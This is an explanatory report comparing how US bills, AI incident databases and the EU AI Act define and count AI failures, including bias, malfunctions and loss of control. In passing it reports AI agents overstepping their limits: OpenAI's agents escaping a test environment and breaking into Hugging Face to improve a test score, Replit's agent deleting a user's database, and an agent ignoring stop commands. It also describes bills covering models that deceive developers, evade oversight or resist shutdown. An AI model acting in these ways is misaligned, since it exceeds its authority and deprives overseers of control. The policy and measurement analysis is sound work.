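The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a July 2026 bill from the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, distinguishes AI safety incidents from AI security incidents. A safety incident is an event that materially increases the risk that an AI system's operation will endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A security incident makes it easier for outsiders to extract information about a system without permission, or to manipulate the system to compromise it or a neighbouring one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would collect voluntary reports of both and would have to "sufficiently differentiate" between them.

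Herzberg's death would clearly be a safety incident, while Amazon's tool would be neither a safety nor a security incident, since a lost job interview endangers nobody's life or property. The definitions have no equivalent of the OECD's category for violations of rights. They also fit the Hugging Face intrusion poorly. Warner's security definition applies when somebody manipulates an AI system, but at Hugging Face the AI systems themselves broke in. If the intrusion endangered property, it was a safety incident, but security specialists would be best able to deal with it.

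Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, offered the amended text of H.R. 9333, a House bill called the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). It defines an AI flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy. The policy can relate to safety, security or "other undesirable effects", and no harm or malicious intent is necessary. Hiring software that could discriminate would therefore have a flaw if the company using it had promised fair hiring, even before anyone applied for a job. NIST would run a voluntary reporting programme and bring interested groups together to agree on definitions of nine terms, including "accidents", "hazards" and "misuse". The groups would also consider classifications that separate safety incidents from security incidents.

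Of the five bills discussed here, only this one has a main definition that could readily cover all three kinds of failure. It leaves the difficult choices to NIST, which would have three years to report to Congress. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* announced the committee's approval in June 2026.

### Bills about frontier models

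Two other House bills would impose duties on companies, and both are narrower. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to report certain events and discoveries. These include attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could seriously help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The bill has no category for bias. The Commerce Department would choose which models the bill covers, based on national security and public safety.

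Moran's proposal is unusually precise about near misses. A developer would have to report a serious event that was reasonably likely to occur and was prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards. This could cover an agent that tried to gain unauthorised access and failed only because an outsider happened to change a password. If the developer's own controls had stopped the agent, the near-miss rule wouldn't apply, but the attempt might still be reportable as an effort to gain unauthorised access.

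The bill would also bar litigants from using the reports as evidence against the developer. This might make companies more candid, but it fits poorly with Hawley's plan to make them pay, because victims would have to establish the facts from other sources. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

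The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has sponsors from both parties, led by the California Republican Jay Obernolte. It uses the term "critical safety incident" for four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model;
- deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce it, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

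A catastrophic risk means a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that three of the four events require no harm. Loss of control is one of these three, but the bill's definitions do not explain the phrase. A developer might have to report a frontier model that deleted one customer's database under the wide European definition, but would not under the narrow one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The House referred this bill to the same committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no later action.

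| Bill | Bias | Malfunction | Loss of control | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Unclear | Often, as loss of control | Seven forms | Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | No | If it endangers life, health, property or the environment | On the same condition | Introduction, July 2026 |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333 | If it violates a policy | If it violates a policy | If it violates a policy | Approval by House Science Committee, June 2026 |
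| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 | No | Not by itself | Yes, including attempts | House Energy and Commerce Committee, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | No | Only in a few catastrophic cases | Yes, without a definition | House Energy and Commerce Committee, July 2026 |

### What happened to the mixed agenda

The FRONTIER Act turned one part of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also divide harms between levels of government. According to BillTrack50's summary, states could no longer impose new duties on AI developers over risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors.

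Later proposals also divide the subject in different ways. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat published a draft to help people harmed by AI systems sue developers, and that on the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks. When Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced their liability bill, it was still a plan. In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for what the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) called "sweeping" AI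 safety legislation.

These five bills don't support the conclusion that mixing the three failures has stalled legislation. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which has a mixed list, has stayed in committee, but so have the two narrow bills about frontier models. H.R. 9333, the one bill that a committee has approved, has the broadest definition. It also imposes no penalties and makes reporting voluntary, which may matter more than its breadth. Bills can also stall after committee approval. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. An incident-reporting bill with a name similar to that of H.R. 9333 won committee approval by voice vote in September 2024, five days after its introduction, and Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no action after that.

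## How do incident databases sort AI failures, and what do their counts miss?

Several bills before Congress would have officials collect reports of AI failures. For now, most of the public evidence comes from three collections that rely mainly on press reports: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and a repository called AIAAIC. Researchers have added several schemes for labelling the events. Anyone who wants to know whether bias, malfunctions or loss of control is most common has to start with those labels, which were mostly designed for other purposes.

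### How an event enters a database

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) presented the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a counterpart to the databases of air accidents and software vulnerabilities. Members of the public submit published reports, such as news articles, and editors group all reports of one event under one number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the editors' working definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. Since an allegation is enough, an event can enter the database before a court or investigator has established what happened. The editors keep a separate list of "issues" for dangers that have not yet produced an event.

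At the OECD, software does this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily routine:

1. A news service that scans more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
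3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If two of three articles describe only a potential harm, an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and assigns labels, such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same event.

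The models in the OECD's monitor apply the OECD's definitions of an incident and a hazard, which cover four kinds of harm. The OECD does not verify the articles they classify, and its methodology page puts the monitor's output at about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another. By mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database (AIID).

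Some of that difference comes from duplicates. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face stayed in the news for months, and the monitor has at least five entries that cover it, all from 2026:

- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (21 July) attributes the attack to a malfunction and classes it as disruption of critical infrastructure.
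- *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (25 July) refers to "malfunction and unauthorized use" and to property damage.
- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (28 July) has "malfunction or misuse", and adds human rights to the types of harm.
- *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (also 28 July) adds a victim at a second technology company.
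- *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (23 August) combines the intrusion with escapes by Meta's and Anthropic's models.

The first entry's written rationale relies on critical infrastructure, but the harm types listed below it are economic and reputational. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers the break-in in a single record, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. Counting entries would therefore give this event five times as much weight in the OECD's data as in the AIID's.

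AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers controversies as well as incidents. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that AIAAIC's taxonomy draws on more than 2,000 real events and maps harms that technical schemes often miss, including harms to people who never dealt with the system directly. This is useful for bias cases, because a job applicant rejected by hiring software is not its user. They also find that the taxonomy lacks the technical depth engineers need to reduce a risk.

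### Labels for harm and labels for causes

The AIID lets outside groups each apply their own taxonomy to the same incidents. Its founders decided against a single official classification, and McGregor expected the taxonomies to compete for users.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed a taxonomy of harm, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* reproduce its definition of AI harm. An incident meets that definition only if an entity experienced a harm event or harm issue directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Two annotators classify each incident independently before others review their work. They distinguish tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which is usually not directly observable and often depends on social norms.

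This scheme classifies bias, meaning differential treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as a "special interest" intangible harm. The charts list race as a basis in 43 incidents, 37 of which met CSET's full definition of AI harm, and sex in 21, of which 18 met it. The category is hard to apply because, as Paeth and colleagues report, annotators often cannot tell whether an intangible harm definitely occurred or only could have. A pedestrian's death is easier to confirm, so a database that required proof of harm would exclude more bias cases than crashes.

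CSET's scheme has no equivalent place for loss of control. Annotators do record how autonomously a system was operating, on three levels. At the first, nobody supervises the system as it acts; at the second, a person watches and can override it; at the third, the system only makes suggestions. This describes the supervision around the system, and doesn't show whether the system exceeded its limits. CSET's first edition came closer. It had a field for the nature of the problem, with three options:

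- "specification", if the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator truly intended;
- "robustness", if the system became unsafe because of its environment or inputs;
- "assurance", if nobody could adequately monitor or control the system during operation.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) deals with technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed it for the usual case, where press reports describe what a system was for but not why it failed. An annotator records the system's goal, uses earlier incidents with the same goal to infer how the system worked, and then looks at incidents involving similar methods for possible causes of the failure. The annotator supports each label with a passage and marks its confidence as "known" or "potential".

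Pittaras and McGregor's worked example concerns a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. The software's goal was obviously translation, and the reports mentioned that Facebook had switched to neural networks. Earlier translation failures, including sexist output from Google Translate, suggested two causes, "distributional bias" and "limited training data". In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor's annotators classified, 51% of the labels were only "potential", and an average incident had almost four technical causes.

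"Distributional bias" in this taxonomy means a skew in what the system learned. This skew can lead to discrimination, a mistranslation or a crash, so a search for the label will return both bias and malfunctions. The taxonomy also has a problem with incidents in which nothing technical failed. Paeth and colleagues give the example of deepfakes, since the software that makes them may work perfectly. Loss of control has no label of its own, although annotators may create new ones.

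Applying either taxonomy takes hours of skilled work, and only some incidents have been labeled. When the AIID had more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that most reports still had only basic details such as a title, a date and the company involved.

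The third scheme, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, covers every incident because a language model assigns the labels. It has two parts, which the AI Incident Database sets out in full. The causal taxonomy has three fields:

- Entity: whether the main cause was an AI system, a human or something else.
- Intent: whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the event came before or after deployment, which means use by end users and not only by developers.

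The domain taxonomy sorts incidents by subject into seven domains and 23 subdomains. Bias belongs mainly to the first domain, "discrimination and toxicity", which also includes chatbots that produce hate speech or pornography. The seventh, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", contains both malfunctions and most loss of control. Malfunctions come under subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness". The nearest match for loss of control is 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". However, cases where a system acquires dangerous capabilities belong in 7.2, and cases where people gradually hand over their decisions to machines belong in 5.2, outside the seventh domain.

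### Coding three familiar events

Amazon's recruiting tool, the Uber crash and the Replit deletion are a fair test of these schemes because each is a standard example of one kind of failure. In the table, labels in plain type come from the AIID's own records, and labels in italics are those that seem to follow from the published definitions.

| | Amazon | Uber | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, type of harm | *Intangible: differential treatment by sex* | *Tangible: death*; no special intangible harm | *Tangible, if a temporary loss of data counts* |
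| CSET first edition, nature of problem | Specification | *Robustness* | *Specification or assurance* |
| GMF, technical cause | *Distributional bias (known)* | *Design omitted jaywalkers (known)* | *Failure to follow instructions (potential)* |
| MIT subdomain | 1.1 Unfair discrimination | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | *7.1 or 7.3* |
| MIT entity | AI | AI | *AI* |
| MIT intent | Unintentional | Unintentional | *Unintentional* |
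| MIT timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | *Post-deployment* |

The last three rows are identical, so MIT's causal taxonomy does not separate the three failures. It separates them well from misuse, which usually has a human cause and an intentional outcome. CSET's types of harm set Amazon apart but group a death with a deleted database. MIT's subdomains can separate all three, but only if the classifier puts Replit in 7.1.

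Some of the labels in the AIID's records are also questionable. Under the MIT definitions, a risk has a human cause if it results from "choosing poor training data", which fairly describes what Amazon's engineers did. Yet the AIID's *Incident 37* lists AI as the responsible entity. *Incident 4* does the same for the Uber crash, although the NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause.

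The crash's timing label looks wrong. The car was a test vehicle with an Uber employee at the wheel, so the crash happened before deployment under MIT's definition. CSET's scheme handles this better because it has a separate field for developers' tests in real-world conditions.

The timing of the Amazon case is harder to settle. According to the AIID's summary, recruiters reportedly never "solely" relied on the tool, which implies that they used it. In a statement printed by Fortune (2018), Amazon denied that they had ever evaluated candidates with it. Either label is therefore defensible. The AIID dates the incident to 10 August 2016, but the project ran from 2014 until about the start of 2017, and the public learned of it only in October 2018. An analyst counting bias incidents by year could reasonably assign it to any year from 2014 to 2018.

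The Uber crash shows why the confidence marks in the GMF taxonomy are useful. In 2018 an account of a software fault rested on two anonymous sources, so a careful annotator would have marked the cause as "potential". In November 2019 the NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents. According to *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019), they showed that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers. An annotator could then change the label to "known", but few AI incidents receive an investigation like that.

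Replit's agent is the hardest of the three to classify. The AI Incident Database's title for *Incident 1152* refers to "unauthorized destructive commands", and an agent that acts against its user's orders seems to fit 7.1, which covers conflict with the goals of "designers or users". But if the agent failed to apply an instruction it had received, 7.3 is the better label. The choice depends on what happened inside the model, which the public evidence doesn't show.

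The intent field works even less well for loss of control. MIT's definition treats an outcome as intentional if it was expected from "pursuing a specific goal", but it does not specify whose goal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better test score, so the break-in served the agents' goal but was an accident from OpenAI's perspective. Labelling it "intentional" would put it in the same category as fraud.

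### What the counts show

The AIID's page on the MIT taxonomy gives exact figures for 988 incidents:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| The other two domains | 40 | 4% |

The domain totals give a misleading picture of the three failures. Of the 261 incidents in the safety domain, 253 are in subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. The other four subdomains, which include AI that pursues its own goals, have eight incidents combined, less than 1% of the whole set. The safety domain's 26% share is therefore almost all malfunctions and is not evidence about loss of control. In the discrimination domain, 115 of the 219 incidents are unfair discrimination, and the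 rest are toxic content or systems that work less well for some groups.

Later versions of the tracker contain more misuse. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview* classed 35% of all incidents under malicious actors and 22% under system failures. For 2025 alone, the share under malicious actors was 57%. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents in the misuse domain. The version online in 2026 has the same two largest domains, and the repository reports that about half of all incidents had an intentional cause, compared with 42% in the set of 988.

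Only 2% of incidents were classified as pre-deployment, a share that has hardly changed between versions. This is partly because outsiders rarely learn about failures inside a company. But the Uber label suggests that the classifier also mislabels some tests, so even publicly known tests may be undercounted.

Severity needs a separate measure, because each incident counts once however bad it was. The AIID counts Herzberg's death as one incident, and does the same for a name-reading system that skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), based on CSET's work. The repository now applies the scale to 13 categories of harm, and users can filter the charts for incidents that reached level 4, "severe", in any category. The tracker's written findings cover domains, intent and timing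 but give no breakdown by severity.

A company called Arcola AI produces all of these labels by running a series of language-model prompts and checks on the AIID's reports. The MIT team says the labels' agreement with a consensus of human experts is "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", and has promised an article on the subject. The team also checks samples by hand and advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

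This is a reasonable standard for large categories, but it offers little reassurance about small ones. If the eight leftover incidents in the safety domain were all cases of loss of control, a classifier that missed every one would lose less than one percentage point of overall agreement. Experts can also agree and be wrong. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between CSET's annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experience.

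The AIID's editors also sort new records by hand, into categories that merge failures in yet another way. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) divides the 148 records added between May and July into ten groups. The Hugging Face intrusion is one of 11 in a group called "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse". Judging by the titles, only two others clearly involve an agent exceeding its operator's limits. One agent tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview posted details of a security flaw on public websites during a test. Most of the group's other records concern people who used or tricked AI systems to commit crimes.

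### Why a count is not a rate

The number of records in a database depends on three quantities. Let *E* be the number of times people use a kind of system, *r* the chance that a single use causes an incident, and *p* the chance that an incident ends up in the database. Then

recorded incidents = *E* × *r* × *p*

Here *E* × *r* is the true number of incidents. A regulator needs the rate, *r*, to judge how dangerous a system is, but a database supplies only the product of *E*, *r* and *p*. If *p* were the same for every kind of failure, each kind's share of recorded incidents would at least match its true share. The invented figures below show what can happen when *p* differs.

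| Invented example | Bias | Malfunction | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (*E*) | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Rate (*r*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| True incidents (*E* × *r*) | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Chance of a record (*p*) | 1% | 40% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 80 | 5 |

Bias accounts for 80% of the actual incidents in this example but only about 11% of the records. Malfunctions have the most records, while loss of control has the highest rate per use. If a new law raised the chance that a loss-of-control incident is recorded from 10% to 60%, the number of these records would rise sixfold, from 5 to 30, even though the agents' behavior had not changed.

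Nobody knows the values of *p*, but there are good reasons to think they differ. An incident enters the database only if somebody notices it, the facts become public, and an editor or software finds and accepts it. Bias tends to go unnoticed because rejected applicants, like Amazon's, cannot see the pattern.

The press may cover a case of bias heavily once it surfaces. The AIID has 34 reports on Amazon's tool and 25 on Herzberg's death, though no applicant is known to have lost a job because of the tool. McGregor described the number of reports as a proxy for interest and wrote that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging, more sensational, or both. These two records suggest that the number is a poor guide to damage.

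A fatal crash on a public road is hard to hide because police attend and reporters can visit the scene. Fraud and deepfakes also leave evidence outside the company that made the software, such as victims and published images, which may be one reason misuse now makes up so much of the database.

Failures inside an AI laboratory usually stop at the second step. Staff may notice that a model has evaded a restriction, but outsiders will hear of it only if the company chooses to publish or has a legal duty to report. The break-in at Hugging Face became public because the victim was outside the laboratory. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI attributed it to its own models.

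The third step depends on where editors look. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) acknowledged that the AIID was available only in English and that its submitters came largely from English-speaking countries. Staff at its partner organisations had supplied much of the early data, which helps to explain why Google, Facebook and Amazon were among the companies with the most incidents. Five years later, Atherton described the opposite effect. After seeing reports of AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched local coverage and worked backwards, and about 15 of the 148 new records concern that small country. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

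Delays also distort comparisons between years. That batch includes both the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the case of a Maryland woman whom police allegedly arrested by mistake in June 2021 after a facial recognition search.

Incident counts also depend on what editors treat as one incident, so better reporting would not remove every distortion. The AIID has one record for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which affected more than 26,000 families, and one for Discord's moderation software reportedly banning more than 8,000 people by mistake. But it has separate records for two crashes in Chicago, two days apart, in which delivery robots from different companies hit bus shelters. Paeth and colleagues recognise the difficulty with the Dutch case, which an editor could count as one scandal or thousands of separate harms. Discrimination is harder to divide into separate incidents than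 physical accidents are, so incident counts tend to understate bias relative to crashes.

Searches that don't rely on news reports can produce very different totals. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of more than 180,000 AI transcripts shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers found 698 incidents related to scheming, about half as many as the 1,366 incidents of all kinds in the AIID in March 2026. Many were probably too minor to interest a newspaper. The number also rose 4.9-fold over the six months. AI agents may have behaved worse, but people may also have used them more or posted their mistakes online more often, and the total is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

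Falling counts are just as ambiguous. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025, according to TIME, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that unfair discrimination has shrunk since 2020 relative to toxic content, which belongs to the same domain. Hiring software may have become fairer, or reporters may have moved on to chatbots and deepfakes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides reports into 14 themes and treats their rise and fall as changes in the share of media coverage. That is a sound use of the data, since a collection of news articles is best at measuring attention.

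Simon Mylius, who produced the AIID's first MIT classifications, is working with the database on a framework that borrows techniques from disease surveillance, TIME reports. Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases they have missed by measuring the overlap between two independent lists. If hospitals and laboratories each find many patients that the other missed, there are probably many more that neither found. This method would be hard to apply to the AIID, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC because all three draw on much the same public reports. Incidents that never become public will be missing from every list, and the overlap between the lists can't be used to estimate how many there are.

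## How does European Union law define a serious AI incident?

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires companies to report serious incidents, whereas the editors of incident databases have no legal duty to record them. The Act's definition therefore determines which events officials will hear about. Two articles require reports of a "serious incident". Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and those reports go mainly to national authorities. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers report to the European Commission's AI Office.

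### Four harms under one term

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
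- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women falls under (c) and a fatal malfunction under (a), so both count as serious incidents. The list closely follows the OECD's but has no equivalent of the OECD's "hazard", and a company does not have to report a near miss.

DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism of the definition's vague or undefined terms. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is unfinished, with bracketed dots in place of some examples, but it shows how officials interpret each part of the definition.

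The draft defines "malfunction" broadly, to include any function that does not perform as intended and any failure to reach the performance stated in the system's technical documentation. Misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and "unexpected system behaviour" all qualify as incidents or malfunctions, but they become reportable only when they lead to one of the four harms. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, even if a human decision came in between. In one of the draft's examples, software misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result and the patient is harmed. In another, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the candidates who passed.

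Harm to health is the easiest of the four to recognise. The draft draws on guidance on medical devices and lists life-threatening illness, impairment of a bodily function, hospitalisation and psychological disease that keeps a person from significant life activities.

Under (b), a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Signs of irreversibility in the draft include contaminated soil, essential records that nobody can reconstruct, and a power substation that would take years to replace. A week-long blackout that left the grid's equipment intact might therefore not qualify under (b), although any deaths it caused would count under (a).

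Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The loss should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. For harm to the environment, the draft refers to existing EU laws on environmental liability and environmental crime.

The part of the definition covering fundamental rights caused the most trouble, because it is the only one of the four parts without the word "serious". Read literally, it could require companies to report the unlawful rejection of a single applicant. The Commission's draft narrows this by saying that companies should report only infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights in the EU's Charter "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system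 that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

The stated reason for the threshold is that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. That is a fair concern, but the threshold has a weak basis in the text. The OECD's definition of a serious incident, which the draft quotes in a footnote, requires a "serious" violation of human rights, so the EU's legislators had a model for the qualifier and did not use it. The threshold also treats the harms unequally, because a single death is enough for a report but a single unlawful refusal of a job is not.

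Limb (c) is also harder to apply because it requires a legal judgement. A company doesn't need a lawyer to establish that somebody died, but to report discrimination it has to conclude that the law has been broken, and usually that its own product was involved. It also has to notice the discrimination, because the reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident. A 2026 amendment makes bias easier to detect by letting more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for that purpose, but it states that they are not obliged to look for bias.

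### Two, ten or fifteen days

Reporting deadlines vary by type of incident, although one definition covers them all. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies to report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link between it and their AI system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death. It is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, presumably because such failures can spread.

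An AI system's maker must also report a "widespread infringement" within two days. The term roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states, and the European Commission's draft adds that the breach must also be a serious incident. A biased hiring product sold across Europe could meet both conditions, and its maker would then have to report it sooner than it would a death. This reading is plausible but not certain, because the draft's examples of collective interests are public health, the environment and democratic institutions.

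The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. The company must investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. These rules apply to both faulty and biased products. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as equality regulators, which have expertise in discrimination cases.

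### Which failures go to other regulators

The exemptions divide the merged category more than the deadlines do. Many industries already had to report accidents, so legislators added the exemptions to keep companies from having to report the same event twice.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires companies to report only infringements of fundamental rights. They report deaths and injuries through the system for medical devices. This makes the draft's example of the misread scan odd, because software that analyses medical images is usually a medical device, and its maker would not have to report the patient's injury under the AI Act.

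The same limit applies to high-risk uses where another EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties. The draft applies it to energy, water and road traffic, and to much of finance. What remains in those industries is discrimination, and the draft supplies some unusual cases:

- a system that decides whose electricity to cut during a shortage and uses a proxy for household income, so that poor areas lose power first;
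- a system that ranks water pipes for replacement using a variable correlated with a neighbourhood's ethnicity;
- a lending model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mainly minority areas.

Article 73 does not apply to cars, aircraft or ships. If an automated car had killed Elaine Herzberg in Europe, its maker would have had no duty to report her death under the AI Act, even though limb (a) of the definition describes it. In 2026 legislators exempted machinery as well, but the Commission must add equivalents of several of the Act's requirements, including Article 73, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

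Of the three standard cases, Amazon's recruiting tool comes closest to a reportable incident. Whether it qualified would depend on how many women lost interviews and on whether recruiters acted on the scores, which is disputed. The Replit deletion does not qualify, both because a general coding agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and because Lemkin got his data back. Of these cases, the definition could therefore cover only the one involving discrimination, even though it seems to treat discrimination and fatal accidents equally.

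### In force, but for whom?

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a last-minute amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change that date. It postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which does not include Article 73, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the postponed sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

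The postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Companies therefore have a duty to report serious incidents involving a category of system whose legal definition does not yet apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as applicable since August 2026 to product-related systems. The article's date is correct, but another provision means the duty covers very little.

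In practice, mandatory reporting of AI discrimination has hardly begun in Europe. Article 111(2), as amended, exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin, including hiring tools on sale today, unless their makers later change the design significantly. According to the European Union's recitals, selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore sell an unchanged product well into the 2030s without ever having to report an incident, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duty of employers and other users to alert the maker to an incident is also postponed.

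### Reports about general-purpose models

The second track, Article 55, is already in effect. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, their developers have had to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

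Article 3(49) defines serious incidents for AI systems, not for the models inside them, and Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, addresses both points. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

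| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement that is also a serious incident | 2 days | No separate entry |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate entry | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
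| Other infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days, if on a large scale | 15 days |

The Code adds only one entry, on security, which also covers a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's control. Other forms of loss of control have no entry. If a model deceived its developer's staff for a month but harmed nobody and breached no security, the deception would not be a serious incident.

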